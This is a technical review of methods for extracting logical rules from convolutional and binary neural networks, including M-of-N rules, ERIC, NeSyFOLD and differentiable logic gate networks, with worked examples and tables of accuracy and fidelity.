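The main experiment used three small networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Each network has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 8 filters, followed by a dense layer of 128 units, each of which takes input from the whole previous layer. The final layer has one unit for each digit and uses softmax to turn scores into probabilities.

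The first network uses ReLU in its convolutional layers. The second uses tanh, which maps any sum to a value between −1 and 1. The third is an autoencoder with ReLU. Its first three layers were trained without labels to compress and reconstruct images, and its final layer was trained separately afterwards.

The lowest error that rules could reach in each layer was about the same in the ReLU and tanh networks, but the tanh network needed much shorter rules to get close to it. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suspect this is because tanh flattens out, giving values near −1 or 1 for all large sums, so a cut-off loses less information and fewer inputs have a small effect.

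In both networks, the dense third layer was much harder to describe than the two convolutional layers. The researchers attribute this to the layer's many inputs that are individually too weak to be included in a rule but together have a large effect. The long tail of small weights in InceptionV1's curve units causes the same problem.

The autoencoder's hidden layers were generally easier to describe. In its second layer, rules with a complexity of 0.144 had an error of 6.1 per cent, while the tanh network's rules had an error of 6.6 per cent at a complexity of 0.18. For very short rules, however, the tanh network had the lower error, at 8.4 per cent compared with 9.6 per cent for the autoencoder. The autoencoder's third layer was also easier to describe than the other networks' third layers.

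The final layers showed the opposite pattern. In the ReLU and tanh networks, this was the only layer with rules that the researchers considered both short and accurate enough. In the autoencoder, no rule of any length was accurate, although the paper's abstract lists autoencoders among the successes. The researchers then tested final layers on two more datasets, Fashion-MNIST and the Olivetti faces, which show 40 people:

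| Dataset | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, β = 0.1 | Complexity, no penalty | Complexity, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.6% | 98.7% | 0.7 | 0.06 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.3% | 98.8% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Olivetti faces | 100% | 99.9% | 0.03 | 0.024 |

For MNIST, a complexity of 0.06 corresponds to a rule such as 3-of-9, while a rule with a complexity of 0.7 would take more than 10²⁷ literals to write out. The small penalty removes nearly all of that length and lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. A few of the 128 inputs are therefore nearly enough to determine each digit.

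These accuracies measure fidelity, or how often a rule agrees with the network, and they need a baseline. If the ten digits are about equally common, a rule that never predicts "7" agrees with the network about 90 per cent of the time. With 40 people pictured equally often, a rule that never predicts person 32 agrees 97.5 per cent of the time. The extracted rules are still much better than these baselines, but the margin is smaller than it looks from the table. The figures are also averages over separate rules, one for each label. If ten rules are each wrong on 1.3 per cent of pictures, the share of pictures on which at least one rule is wrong is between 1.3 and 13 per cent.

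One of the face rules gives person 32 as the output when at least three of these five literals hold: units 71 and 154 are active, and units 228, 238 and 246 are inactive. This rule matches the network on every picture in the dataset. Odense then generated images that maximise each literal and found that none of the five depends on a single region of the picture, so the rule does not combine separate features such as a nose, a chin and a pair of eyes. Bright areas around the shoulders mattered to all five literals.

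### How much the failures show

Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest that it may be impossible to use rule extraction as a general way to explain a network's internal logic, but in their discussion they leave open whether better methods could overcome the limits they found.

One possible cause is the search. Odense proves that sorting inputs by weight finds the most accurate M-of-N rule when the inputs are binary and every combination is equally likely, but neighbouring pixels are far from independent. Suppose ten pixels always share one value and have a weight of 1 each, an eleventh has a weight of 0.9, and the unit's threshold is 10.5. A rule with two literals, any one of the ten AND the eleventh, then describes the unit exactly. The search adds pixels in order of weight, so it must include all ten before the eleventh, and the shortest correct rule it can find is 11-of-11.

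To check their search, the researchers compared it with CORELS, a program that finds the best possible list of if-then rules within set limits. On small networks trained on tables of data, the M-of-N rules were between about 0.7 and 3 percentage points less accurate at roughly similar complexity. In the worst case, their error was 9.7 per cent instead of 6.6, which is nearly 50 per cent more mistakes, though the researchers call the difference marginal. CORELS ran out of memory on a network with 25 hidden units, and the researchers did not run it on the convolutional networks, so the size of the gap is unknown in the layers where the M-of-N rules failed.

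The form of the rules also matters, because a unit with one important input and several less important ones may not compute any M-of-N function, as in the earlier example of the car unit with weights 3, 1 and 1.

A better search would not reduce the errors that come from the cut-offs. Suppose a unit adds up 100 independent inputs, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and is active when the sum exceeds 50. If each input has one cut-off, at 0.5, the best possible rule of any kind over these 100 literals is that about half or more of them must be true. This rule is wrong about 17 per cent of the time, because it treats an input of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99. With three cut-offs for each input, at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, an M-of-N rule over the 300 literals would be wrong only about 8 per cent of the time. Odense expects that in real networks, too, more cut-offs would give greater accuracy but longer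 rules.

In his most revealing test, Odense applied principal component analysis, which replaces a layer's activations with uncorrelated weighted sums of them, and extracted rules about these sums instead of about single units. The autoencoder's final layer, which no rule had described well, became much easier to describe. The final layers of the other two networks, which had been easy, became hard, and the other layers hardly changed. Odense calls the results inconclusive, but they suggest that a layer with no short rules about its units can still have short rules about combinations of them, as one would expect if concepts are distributed across units. The argument from distributed representation would then count against using one symbol per unit, but not against using rules.

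Odense shows that propositional logic can describe any feed-forward network (one without loops) as precisely as one likes, so "impossible" also cannot mean that no logical description exists. But there may be no description short enough to understand. *NN2Rules* (2022) illustrates the difference on data whose inputs are all categories. Its full list of rules matches the network's accuracy but is long.

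These networks have only three hidden layers. Success in describing the final layer of a digit classifier with M-of-N rules is weak evidence that such rules would describe a network that distinguishes a thousand kinds of object.

*A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2022) later developed the theory but did not repeat the experiment. It defines when a network encodes a set of logical statements. Each state of the network must represent an assignment of true and false, and the states it settles into must correspond to the assignments that make all the statements true. For example, one small network encodes "C if A", "C if B" and "A". Starting with A false and B and C true, it settles after two updates on A and C true and B false. The definition gives an exact standard for building known statements into a network, but it does not show whether short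 rules can describe trained hidden layers.

### Joining the layers

All the errors above were measured one layer at a time. The researchers gave each rule the network's true activations as input, so mistakes in one layer's rules could not affect the next. They did not try chaining the rules together to replace the whole network.

Chaining requires each unit to have a single cut-off, but this method chooses new cut-offs for every target. The rules for each target can therefore be perfect and still fail to chain. This happens with the two hidden units from the first section, h₁ = c + s and h₂ = c − s + 1. "Blue" is equivalent to "h₁ ≥ 1 AND h₂ ≥ 1", and "circle" is equivalent to "h₁ ≥ 1 AND NOT h₂ ≥ 2". The first rule cuts h₂ at 1 and the second cuts it at 2, and no single pair of cut-offs works for both colour and shape.

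Odense argues that chained rules would be no better than the rules for the worst layer, and concludes that his networks have no accurate set of chained rules. This is plausible but not certain, since some errors in a hidden layer may not change the label. The next section covers a method that extracts a logic program over several layers.

Some layers may not need rules of their own. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) extracts rules that predict the network's label from its hidden layers. On a table of particle-physics measurements, using only every third hidden layer halved the number of rules and reduced fidelity very little. Skipping layers is useful for predicting the output, but it leaves out the intermediate steps that a claim about part-whole structure must describe.

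### Images made to fool the network

Odense and d'Avila Garcez also replaced the final layer of the MNIST network with extracted rules and tested the result on 1,000 adversarial images. These are images with small changes, calculated from the network's gradients, that make the network give the wrong answer. The original network got none right, while the version with the most complex rules got 376 right.

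They present this as a possible defence against such attacks, but it also shows that the rules did not reproduce the network's behaviour faithfully on these images. The rules disagreed with the network on at least 376 of the 1,000 images, even though each final-layer rule had matched it almost perfectly on ordinary digits. The first three layers were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from replacing the final weighted sums with rules.

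The error rate on adversarial images rose as the rules got shorter, from 62.4 per cent for the longest rules to 80.8 per cent for the shortest. Odense had expected shorter rules to resist the attack better, because they ignore the many weak inputs that an attacker can push in the same direction. The rules helped much less on the face network, where error rates were 82 per cent or more under the two main attacks.

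Fidelity on a sample of test pictures is therefore weak evidence of fidelity on pictures unlike those in the sample. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which a rule counts as correct only if it holds for every possible input. It classifies types of rules by the computational complexity of verifying them.

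## Logic programs extracted from VGG16

ERIC, unlike the M-of-N method, gives each unit a single cut-off before extracting any rules, so the conclusions of one layer's rules can serve as conditions in the next layer's rules. Townsend and colleagues used ERIC on VGG16, a classifier with 13 convolutional layers followed by three dense layers.

### From activation maps to rules

The user picks a convolutional layer. The network runs as usual up to that layer, and the logic program computes the label from that layer's output.

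ERIC first binarises each unit's norm (the sum of the absolute values in its map), using the unit's average norm over the training images as the threshold. It also treats each label as a unit that is active when the network predicts that label, so it fits the rules to the network's predictions rather than the correct labels.

Next it grows a decision tree, which sorts the training pictures by whether a unit is active, using one unit at a time. At each split, it picks the unit that most lowers the Gini impurity, 1 − Σp², where each p is the share of pictures with a given label. If the network labels 30 pictures "desert", 30 "forest" and 30 "street", the impurity is 1 − 3 × (1/3)² = 0.67. A unit that is active for 22 of the streets and two of the forests splits the pictures into groups with impurities of 0.15 and 0.60, or 0.48 when weighted by size. The process then repeats within each group.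 It stops at a set depth, or when a new branch would hold less than 1 per cent of the pictures in the branch above it.

Each path through the tree becomes a rule, with the most common label at the end of the path as its conclusion. For example, if a path through "crowd active" and "grass inactive" ends mostly in the label "street", the rule is "if crowd and not grass, then street". ERIC also merges rules when a condition makes no difference, so "if A and B, then C" and "if A and not B, then C" become "if A, then C".

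To extend the program backwards, ERIC grows similar trees for the units of layer 13 from those of layer 12, and so on. When the program runs, it applies cut-offs only at the layer where it takes over from the network, and the rules determine every later truth value.

### Road scenes in groups of three

Townsend and colleagues chose five kinds of road scene from Places365 and trained VGG16 from scratch on each of the ten possible sets of three. Programs that started from layer 13 and used trees of depth 5 did best on validation pictures. With these settings, they scored as follows on the test pictures of four of the sets:

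| Scenes | Network's accuracy | Program's accuracy | Rules | Literals | Total conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert road, forest road, street | 94.7% | 90.3% | 25 | 33 | 127 |
| Desert road, forest road, highway | 81.5% | 81.4% | 36 | 48 | 196 |
| Forest road, highway, street | 87.1% | 71.6% | 34 | 56 | 185 |
| Driveway, forest road, street | 90.9% | 69.6% | 33 | 47 | 181 |

Across the ten sets, the programs scored an average of 9.5 percentage points below the networks. The gap was about 16 points for the three sets that include both driveways and streets, and about 7 for the rest. Driveways and streets tend to contain the same things, such as houses, cars and trees, but in different amounts and positions. A binarised norm loses most of the information about amounts and positions, which might explain the larger gap, though nobody has tested this.

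Deeper trees improved accuracy and fidelity but made the programs longer. Programs that started from later layers also tended to do better, except at layer 10. Layers 10 and 13 both feed into pooling, so Townsend and colleagues suspect that pooling a map before binarising it helps.

All of these programs replace only the end of the network. Adding rules for earlier layers, one layer at a time from 13 back to 8, lowered accuracy and made the programs grow exponentially. Each unit used in one layer's rules needs its own rules, which use more units from the layer before. If the rules for each unit use ten others, one unit leads to ten in the previous layer and up to 100 in the layer before that, until the rules use all 512 units in a layer. The programs grew this way even though the researchers had made the trees stop branching earlier to limit the growth.

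### What "crowd and not grass" means

The first of the 25 rules for desert roads, forest roads and streets is "if crowd and not grass, then street". The network chooses only between these three scenes, and people are rare in the other two, so a crowd without grass points to a street. It would be a poor rule about streets in general, since beaches can be crowded and some streets have grass.

The labels also describe the units only loosely. Townsend and colleagues labelled each unit from the ten training pictures that activated it most. For "crowd", all ten were streets, and for "grass", most showed desert with patches of grass. The rule is therefore closer to "if the busy-street unit is active and the grassy-desert unit is not, then street". Another rule gives "desert" when the "grass" unit is active and three tree units are inactive, which makes sense because the pictures behind the "grass"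 label mostly showed desert.

On this reading, the rules combine evidence for and against whole scenes rather than building a street from its parts. A literal is true for any picture that gives its unit an above-average norm, and most of those pictures played no role in choosing the label. La Rosa and colleagues found that a unit's weaker activations often correspond to different concepts than its strongest ones, so "crowd" may be true of many pictures without a crowd.

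The researchers also show three pictures that the network and the program misclassify in the same way. One is a forest with people and no grass, which both label "street". Shared mistakes are better evidence of fidelity than shared correct answers, because two classifiers can easily be right for different reasons. But three chosen pictures can't show how often the network and the program make the same mistakes. The translations of the rules into words also need some care, because one rule's conclusion is "street" in the paper's list of rules and "forest" in its discussion.

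### Default rules with exceptions

*NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) replaces ERIC's decision tree with FOLD-SE-M, an algorithm that learns default rules. A default rule holds unless an exception applies, as in "X flies if X is a bird and X is not a penguin". NeSyFOLD always starts from the last convolutional layer. It calculates the norm as the square root of the sum of squared activations, and sets each unit's cut-off at 0.6 times the mean norm plus 0.7 times the standard deviation.

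An invented example shows how the learning works. Suppose there are 100 bathrooms and 100 bedrooms, and a unit for bathtubs is active in 90 of the bathrooms and 20 of the bedrooms. FOLD-SE-M can start with "bathroom if bathtub", because a setting allows some errors at this stage. It then swaps the roles of the two classes among the 110 pictures that the rule covers, and looks for a condition that picks out the 20 bedrooms. If a unit for beds is active in 18 of those bedrooms and two of the bathrooms, the result is:

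- bathroom if bathtub and not exception 1
- exception 1 if bed

Together, these rules cover 88 bathrooms and two bedrooms. The algorithm can look for exceptions to exceptions in the same way. A second setting excludes rules that cover too few pictures.

Padalkar and colleagues compared their programs with ERIC's published results. Size is the total number of conditions in all the rules.

| Pictures | ERIC accuracy | ERIC fidelity | ERIC size | NeSyFOLD accuracy | NeSyFOLD fidelity | NeSyFOLD size |
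|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 89% | 89% | 52 | 92% | 93% | 28 |
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 81% | 82% | 118 | 84% | 85% | 49 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 90% | – | 127 | 92% | 94% | 26 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 75% | – | 176 | 79% | 83% | 60 |
| Five kinds of room | 63% | 65% | 171 | 64% | 67% | 131 |
| Ten kinds of room | 36% | 39% | 208 | 42% | 46% | 131 |
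| 43 traffic signs | 73% | 73% | 626 | 75% | 75% | 418 |

NeSyFOLD also produces fewer rules than ERIC. Padalkar and Gupta (2023), in *Using Logic Programming and Kernel-Grouping for Improving Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, report an average of 13 rules for desert roads, forest roads and streets, compared with ERIC's 25, and an average of 23 for desert roads, driveways and highways, compared with ERIC's 32.

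The NeSyFOLD program's higher accuracy may come mostly from a better network, because NeSyFOLD's VGG16 was pretrained on ImageNet while ERIC's was trained from scratch. On desert roads, driveways and highways, NeSyFOLD's network was 89 per cent accurate and ERIC's was 83.6 per cent. The NeSyFOLD program was 10 percentage points less accurate than its network, and the ERIC program was 8.6 points less accurate than its own. On desert roads, forest roads and streets, the losses were 4 points for NeSyFOLD and 4.4 for ERIC.

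The difference in size is much larger, but the condition counts are not directly comparable. NeSyFOLD's rules form an ordered list, and a rule applies only if every rule above it has failed. In one program for the road scenes, the first rule is "street if building" and the second is "forest road if tree", with two exceptions. The second rule therefore also requires "not building", but the count leaves this condition out. ERIC's rules come from separate paths through a decision tree, so each one states all its conditions.

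Both methods get much worse as the number of classes grows. Padalkar and colleagues attribute this to binarisation, because more classes require more units and each unit loses information when it is reduced to true or false. With ten kinds of room, NeSyFOLD agrees with the network on fewer than half of the pictures, even though the researchers extracted those rules using only the 10 per cent of pictures in each class that the network classified most confidently. On MNIST digits, NeSyFOLD reached 91 per cent fidelity with about 90 rules. The short M-of-N rules for the final layer of a small network averaged 98.7 per cent, but each digit's rule was scored separately.

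### Labels from marked pixels

NeSyFOLD labels its units automatically, using pictures in which people have marked the pixels of each object. It takes the ten pictures that activate a unit most, keeps only the regions where the unit is active, and measures what share of those regions each concept covers. If a unit scores 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers, and the user sets a margin of 0.1, the label becomes "cabinets1_door1". The numbers in the label distinguish units that receive the same word.

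The researchers call this score IoU, but it divides the overlap by the unit's active area alone instead of by the total area that the unit and the object cover together. This favours large background objects. Suppose a unit is active on 100 pixels, 60 on a wall and 40 on a towel, in a picture with 10,000 pixels of wall and 50 of towel. The NeSyFOLD score is 0.6 for the wall and 0.4 for the towel. The usual IoU is 60/10,040, or about 0.006, for the wall and 40/110, or about 0.36, for the towel. NeSyFOLD would name this unit "wall", although it is active on most of the towel and almost none of the wall.

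Some of the published rules for bathrooms depend on units labelled "wall". Padalkar and Gupta think these units probably respond to tiles, which the image annotators had labelled as wall. They may well be right, but the scoring would favour the label "wall" in any case.

Another of their units is labelled "cabinet4_wall5". They acknowledge that it could respond to cabinets and walls separately, or to places where a cabinet meets a wall, and the label fits both. The first would be a plain OR of two objects, while the second would be an arrangement of parts, which is the kind of response needed to support a claim of part-whole structure.

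Padalkar and colleagues checked their labels by hand on test images that the program classified correctly. They counted a label as right if any of its concepts was visible in the region where the unit was active. Wider margins gave better results, but this was bound to happen because they allow more concepts per label and only one has to be visible.

They also suggest, as future work, writing rules for new classes from units that already have labels, such as "beach if sand and water". If this worked without retraining, it would be a form of compositional generalisation in which a person supplies the combination. It could fail with units like ERIC's "grass" unit, which mostly responds to grassy deserts and may be no use for recognising a lawn.

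### Groups of similar units

Several units often respond to the same thing, and a program that uses only one of them depends on that unit's cut-off. Padalkar and Gupta therefore group units. For each unit, they take the ten pictures that activate it most and compare its maps with those of every other unit by cosine similarity. This is 1 if two maps have the same pattern and 0 if they are active in entirely different places. Units with an average similarity above 0.8 join the group, and the average of their norms replaces the single unit's norm.

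Grouping cut the average program for bathrooms and bedrooms from 28 conditions to 11, and the one for five kinds of room from 131 to 83. Accuracy hardly changed. The average program for desert roads, driveways and highways shrank less, from 60 conditions to 53.

With ten kinds of room, grouping raised average fidelity from 23 to 33 per cent. Its main effect was to make the algorithm more likely to find any rules. Two of the five runs found none without grouping, and one found none with it. If the failed runs count as zero, which fits the published spread of results, the successful runs had an average fidelity of about 38 per cent without grouping and 41 per cent with it. Grouping also made the successful runs' programs longer on this task, increasing them from about 130 conditions to about 230.

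Grouping units helps when several of them share a feature, but it cannot separate multiple features represented by a single unit, as happens in superposition.

### Training filters to suit the rules

Another approach is to change the network so that its units are easier to turn into symbols. *Elite BackProp*, by Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi, who also built ERIC, adds a term to the training objective that ties each class to a few "elite" filters. The term encourages the filters most likely to be active for a class and penalises the others. The method needs no labels for object parts, and the paper reports no loss of accuracy.

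This should help with binarisation. If a unit's norm is 0 for most pictures and 10 for the rest, almost any cut-off in between will separate the two groups, but if its norms are spread evenly from 3 to 7, every cut-off in that range will separate some pictures that have nearly the same norm.

Padalkar and colleagues retrained their networks this way, with five elite filters per class for the smaller tasks and 20 for the two largest. The programs shrank by between 50 and 77 per cent. For desert roads, forest roads and streets, the program shrank from 26 conditions to seven, and fidelity fell from 94 to 92 per cent. For traffic signs, it shrank from 418 conditions to 99, and average fidelity rose from 75 to 85 per cent, though fidelity varied a lot between runs.

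These shorter programs describe the retrained networks, so they don't show that the originals had a simple logic that ERIC missed. They may also reveal less about composition. If training produces a filter that is active for streets and little else, "street if unit 12" will be an accurate rule, but any combining of parts happens in earlier layers that the rule doesn't cover.

*Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* (2025) groups Elite BackProp with methods from Zhang and colleagues (2018) and Shen and colleagues (2021). All of these methods train a network so that only a few filters represent each class, which leaves fewer outputs to binarise. The paper describes this as only a partial remedy, because training still does not prepare the remaining filters for the cut-off that later binarises their outputs.

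Zhang and colleagues had started from the problem that one filter may respond to several parts. According to Townsend and colleagues, Zhang's group first separated the parts mixed together in each filter and arranged them in an explanatory graph, with one level for each convolutional layer and links between related parts. They then trained networks whose filters were less mixed, and built a decision tree from the parts in the top convolutional layer. Unlike ERIC, the graphs allow a filter to represent more than one concept. However, they can include only parts that are present, so they cannot express "not grass", and they link parts without stating a rule that someone could run.

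The July 2026 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* still presents NeSyFOLD as a way to extract rules from convolutional networks. It argues that these networks suit rule extraction better than transformers do, because each filter naturally detects a local visual concept. This is too optimistic as a general claim, because Mu and Andreas found many polysemantic units in a scene classifier, and the success of Elite BackProp suggests that ordinary training often leaves filters that are hard to use as symbols.

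### Position disappears in the norm

The norms that ERIC and NeSyFOLD compute for a feature map don't change when the activity moves within the map, so neither method's rules can require wheels to be below windows. Arrangement can still affect the program through what each unit detects. Each position in layer 13 of VGG16 takes in a square 196 pixels wide, which is most of a 224-pixel-wide image, so a single unit could detect a whole car with its parts in the right places. The program would then have one symbol for the whole car, with no rule stating how its parts are arranged.

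The loss of positions matters more when a program covers several layers. Each filter in layer 13 has different weights for different positions in the maps of layer 12, but ERIC's rules for that filter use only the norms of those maps. Townsend and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy over several layers to binarisation, but the lost positions may also contribute.

A program could keep the positions by using a separate literal for each cell. After pooling, layer 13 has 512 maps of 7 × 7 cells, so this would take 25,088 literals instead of 512. According to Townsend and colleagues, Bologna and Fossati write rules about single cells. But because there are so many cells to handle, they classify pictures using only their rules for the dense layers and keep those for the convolutional layers as explanations. A compromise would be to compute one norm for the top half of each map and another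 for the bottom half, which would give 1,024 literals. A rule could then require windows in the top half and wheels in the bottom half, though it would fail for a small car in one corner.

Ignoring position may make little difference for VGG16 on ordinary photographs. Brendel and Bethge found that the network still classified most pictures correctly after their layout was scrambled. Neither ERIC's nor NeSyFOLD's developers report testing their programs on scrambled scenes.

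### Accurate programs and faithful ones

For desert roads, forest roads and highways, ERIC's program was 81.4 per cent accurate on test pictures and the network 81.5 per cent. They could still have disagreed on up to 37 per cent of those pictures, if they never misclassified the same one. They were not equivalent, since the network scored 95 per cent on the training pictures and the program 85, which means they disagreed on at least a tenth of them.

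Townsend and colleagues give fidelity only in charts that average over many settings, but the accuracies limit the possible fidelity of each program. For desert roads, forest roads and streets, fidelity on the test pictures must lie between 85 and 95.6 per cent. For driveways, forest roads and streets, it cannot exceed 78.7 per cent.

NeSyFOLD's figures allow a closer look. Fidelity and accuracy both count the pictures that the network and the program get right. Fidelity also counts those on which they make the same mistake, and accuracy also counts those that only the program gets right. Hence

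fidelity − accuracy = same mistake − only the program right.

The network for five kinds of room was 85 per cent accurate, so a perfect copy's fidelity would exceed its accuracy by 15 percentage points. The NeSyFOLD program's fidelity was 67 per cent and its accuracy 64 per cent, a difference of 3 points. The program must therefore have repeated the network's mistake on between 3 and 9 per cent of all pictures, or between a fifth and three fifths of the network's mistakes.

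That is more than chance would produce. If the program were right 64 per cent of the time whether or not the network was, and spread its errors evenly over the other labels, the difference would be about −8 points. So the program follows the network to some extent. But the two share all 13 convolutional layers, and if those layers respond poorly to a picture, both may give the same wrong label even if they reach it in different ways.

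ERIC learns its rules from the network's predicted labels. Padalkar and colleagues do not specify whether NeSyFOLD learns from those or from the correct labels. If it uses the correct labels, the program is a new classifier built on the network's features and is not trained to copy the layers it replaces.

Even a program fitted to the network's labels can rely on different units from the network. Suppose units 12 and 30 are both active for nearly all streets, but the network's dense layers give weight only to unit 12. If the cut-off for unit 30 happens to separate streets slightly better, the decision tree will choose unit 30. The rule "street if unit 30" will then agree with the network on almost every picture, even though the network ignores unit 30. NeSyFOLD can print a justification for each answer, listing the rule that applied and the conditions that made it true. Here it would cite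 unit 30, which is exactly how the program reached its answer but would be a false explanation of the network's. Setting unit 30 to zero would expose the difference, because only the program's answer would change.

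## Networks made of binary units or logic gates

ERIC and NeSyFOLD lose information when they reduce graded activations to true or false. A binary neural network avoids this loss because every hidden unit outputs one of only two values, both during and after training. Many binary networks also restrict the weights to −1 and 1.

Recording a binary unit's output for every possible input produces a truth table that describes the unit exactly in logic. *LogicNets* (2020), a paper on designing networks for programmable chips, points out that this works however complicated the unit is inside. However, the table doubles in length with each extra input bit.

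### A small filter as a formula

Suppose a two-by-two filter has weights of 1 in its top row and −1 in its bottom row, and the picture contains only black (0) and white (1) pixels. Call the top pixels a and b and the bottom pixels c and d. With a threshold of 0.5, the unit is active when the top row has more white pixels than the bottom row. That is true of five of the 16 possible patches:

| a | b | c | d | Sum |
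|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first two patches differ only in c, so "a AND b AND NOT d" covers both. Pairing the first patch with each of the others in the same way gives

The formula (a AND b AND NOT d) OR (a AND b AND NOT c) OR (a AND NOT c AND NOT d) OR (b AND NOT c AND NOT d) is true exactly when at least three of the conditions a, b, NOT c and NOT d hold.

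This is a formula in disjunctive normal form, an OR of terms that each join literals with AND. It is also the 3-of-4 rule over a, b, NOT c and NOT d, written out in full. *TT-Sparse* (2026) automates both steps for units with few inputs. It lists every input combination, then uses a standard algorithm to find a minimal formula.

Burkhardt, Brugger and colleagues (2020), in *Rule Extraction from Binary Neural Networks with Convolutional Rules for Model Validation*, proposed applying such a formula the way a network applies a filter. The formula moves across the picture, and its letters stand for places within a patch. Unlike ERIC's norms, these rules keep the arrangement of their inputs. The formula for the filter above has 12 literals however large the picture is. Rules that named each pixel by its place in the whole picture would need 12 literals for each of the filter's 27 × 27 = 729 positions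 in a 28 × 28 picture, or 8,748 in total. Max pooling also translates exactly, as an OR, because the largest of several binary values is 1 whenever any of them is 1.

### Fitting a formula to each filter

Listing every combination of inputs soon becomes impossible as filters grow. A three-by-three filter that spans 16 binary maps has 144 inputs, so its truth table would have more than 10⁴³ rows. One solution is to design the network so that each filter reads only a few bits. *Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables* (2023) extracts rules that exactly reproduce the output of such a network, although a later step that reduces the number of rules can lower accuracy.

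Burkhardt and colleagues instead search for an approximate formula, even though the network is binary. The search starts from a random formula with a set number of terms, 40 in the main experiments, and repeatedly picks a patch that the formula gets wrong. If the unit is active but the formula is false, the search deletes literals from one of the terms. If the unit is inactive but the formula is true, it adds a literal. For later layers, the search uses the earlier formulas' outputs as inputs and fits new formulas to the network's own activations, so the new formulas may compensate for earlier mistakes. Odense and d'Avila Garcez, by contrast, gave each layer's rules the network's true activations as inputs and never chained the rules across layers.

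The test networks had two convolutional layers and learned to separate one class from the other nine, with half of the pictures in that class. The pictures came from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 colour pictures of ten kinds of object and animal). Dithering first reduced them to binary pixels, using patterns of black and white dots to imitate grey. For comparison, the same search also learned formulas from the pictures and the network's labels alone.

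On all three datasets, the layer-by-layer formulas agreed with the network more often than the black-box ones did. The preprint calls the advantage on CIFAR-10 slight, while the journal version (2021) calls it the largest of the three. The layer-by-layer formulas were not much more accurate at the task itself. In the journal version's tests, the two kinds of formula did not differ significantly in accuracy on MNIST (p = 0.52) or CIFAR-10 (p = 0.08), and the network was more accurate than both on every dataset.

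The layered formulas had a clearer lead on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST when the task was to recognise everything except the chosen class. The limit of 40 terms may explain this. An OR of six pairs, such as "(a AND b) OR (c AND d) OR …", has six terms, but its negation has 2⁶ = 64, which is over the limit. If an earlier layer has a formula h for the six pairs, the next layer needs only "NOT h".

To display a formula, Burkhardt and colleagues draw each term as a picture, with white for pixels that must be on, black for pixels that must be off and grey for the rest. They then add the pictures together. Formulas with few terms often highlighted a single pixel, while longer ones produced blurry prototypes of digits and clothes. These prototypes came from filters as large as the whole image. Smaller filters have the advantage of keeping convolutional rules short, but they gave nothing interpretable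 on MNIST.

### Training with logic gates

Another approach avoids extraction altogether by building the network from logic gates. Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, replace each filter's weighted sum with a small tree of gates. Each gate has two inputs, which makes four input combinations and 2⁴ = 16 possible functions, including AND, OR and XOR. A tree of depth 2 computes

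f₃(f₁(a₁, a₂), f₂(a₃, a₄)),

where each f is one of the 16 functions and each a is a bit at a particular place in the patch. The program picks those places at random before training and never changes them. The same tree applies at every position of the picture, and an OR replaces max pooling.

Logic gates cannot be trained directly by gradients because their outputs do not change smoothly. Petersen and colleagues therefore let the inputs, a₁ and a₂, take any value between 0 and 1 during training. AND becomes a₁a₂ and XOR becomes a₁ + a₂ − 2a₁a₂. Each formula gives the probability that the gate outputs 1 if its inputs are independent and equal 1 with probabilities a₁ and a₂. For inputs of 0.9 and 0.8, AND gives 0.72 and XOR gives 0.26.

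The choice of gate is also gradual at first. Each gate has 16 trainable numbers, one for each possible function. Softmax turns these into weights that add up to 1, and the gate outputs the weighted average of all 16 functions. With a weight of 0.7 on AND and 0.3 on XOR, the output for the inputs above is 0.7 × 0.72 + 0.3 × 0.26 = 0.58. After training, the function with the largest weight replaces the mixture, so this gate becomes an AND. This changes its output for two true inputs from 0.7 to 1, but most gates settle almost entirely on one function during training, so the network loses little accuracy.

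These trees do not compute the same functions as ordinary filters. A single gate can compute XOR, which no single threshold unit can. But a depth-2 tree that uses each pixel once cannot compute the 3-of-4 rule above. The rule depends on whether zero, one or two of the first pair of literals are true, and the first gate's one-bit output cannot distinguish these three cases.

The 2022 version, *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, had no convolutions and connected its gates at random. On CIFAR-10, the two versions compare with other discrete networks as follows, using accuracies measured after the gates were fixed:

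| Network | Accuracy | Logic gates |
|---|---|---|
| Random connections, largest (2022) | 62.14% | 5.12 million |
| Gate trees, S | 60.38% | 0.40 million |
| Gate trees, M | 71.01% | 3.08 million |
| Gate trees, B | 80.17% | 16.0 million |
| Gate trees, L | 84.99% | 28.9 million |
| Gate trees, G | 86.29% | 61.0 million |
| Truth-table network, large | 70.75% | 189 million |
| XNOR-Net, a binary network | 86.28% | 1,780 million |
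| BinaryNet, a binary network | 88.60% | 4,090 million |

Part of the improvement came from making deep networks easier to train. Each gate starts out mostly passing its first input through unchanged, and without this the L network's accuracy fell from 84.99 to 76.18 per cent. Petersen and colleagues also supply the three largest networks with edge and curvature detectors as their first features, which InceptionV1 had to learn.

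*LILogic Net* (2025) learns the connections as well as the gates. It reaches about 52 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 8,000 gates, close to what the 2022 design achieved with 48,000. *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* (2026) keeps four stages of gate trees with OR pooling but changes how the last stage works.

### Clauses for a network's last hidden layer

*CRISP* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules from binary convolutional networks with six convolutional layers. In one version only the weights are binary, and in the other the activations are binary too. The rules predict the last hidden layer, which has 256 units, and the sign of each unit's sum gives one bit. A separate Tsetlin machine predicts each bit from the picture by learning AND clauses that vote for or against an output. The literals in these clauses are pixel conditions such as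 "this pixel is brighter than half".

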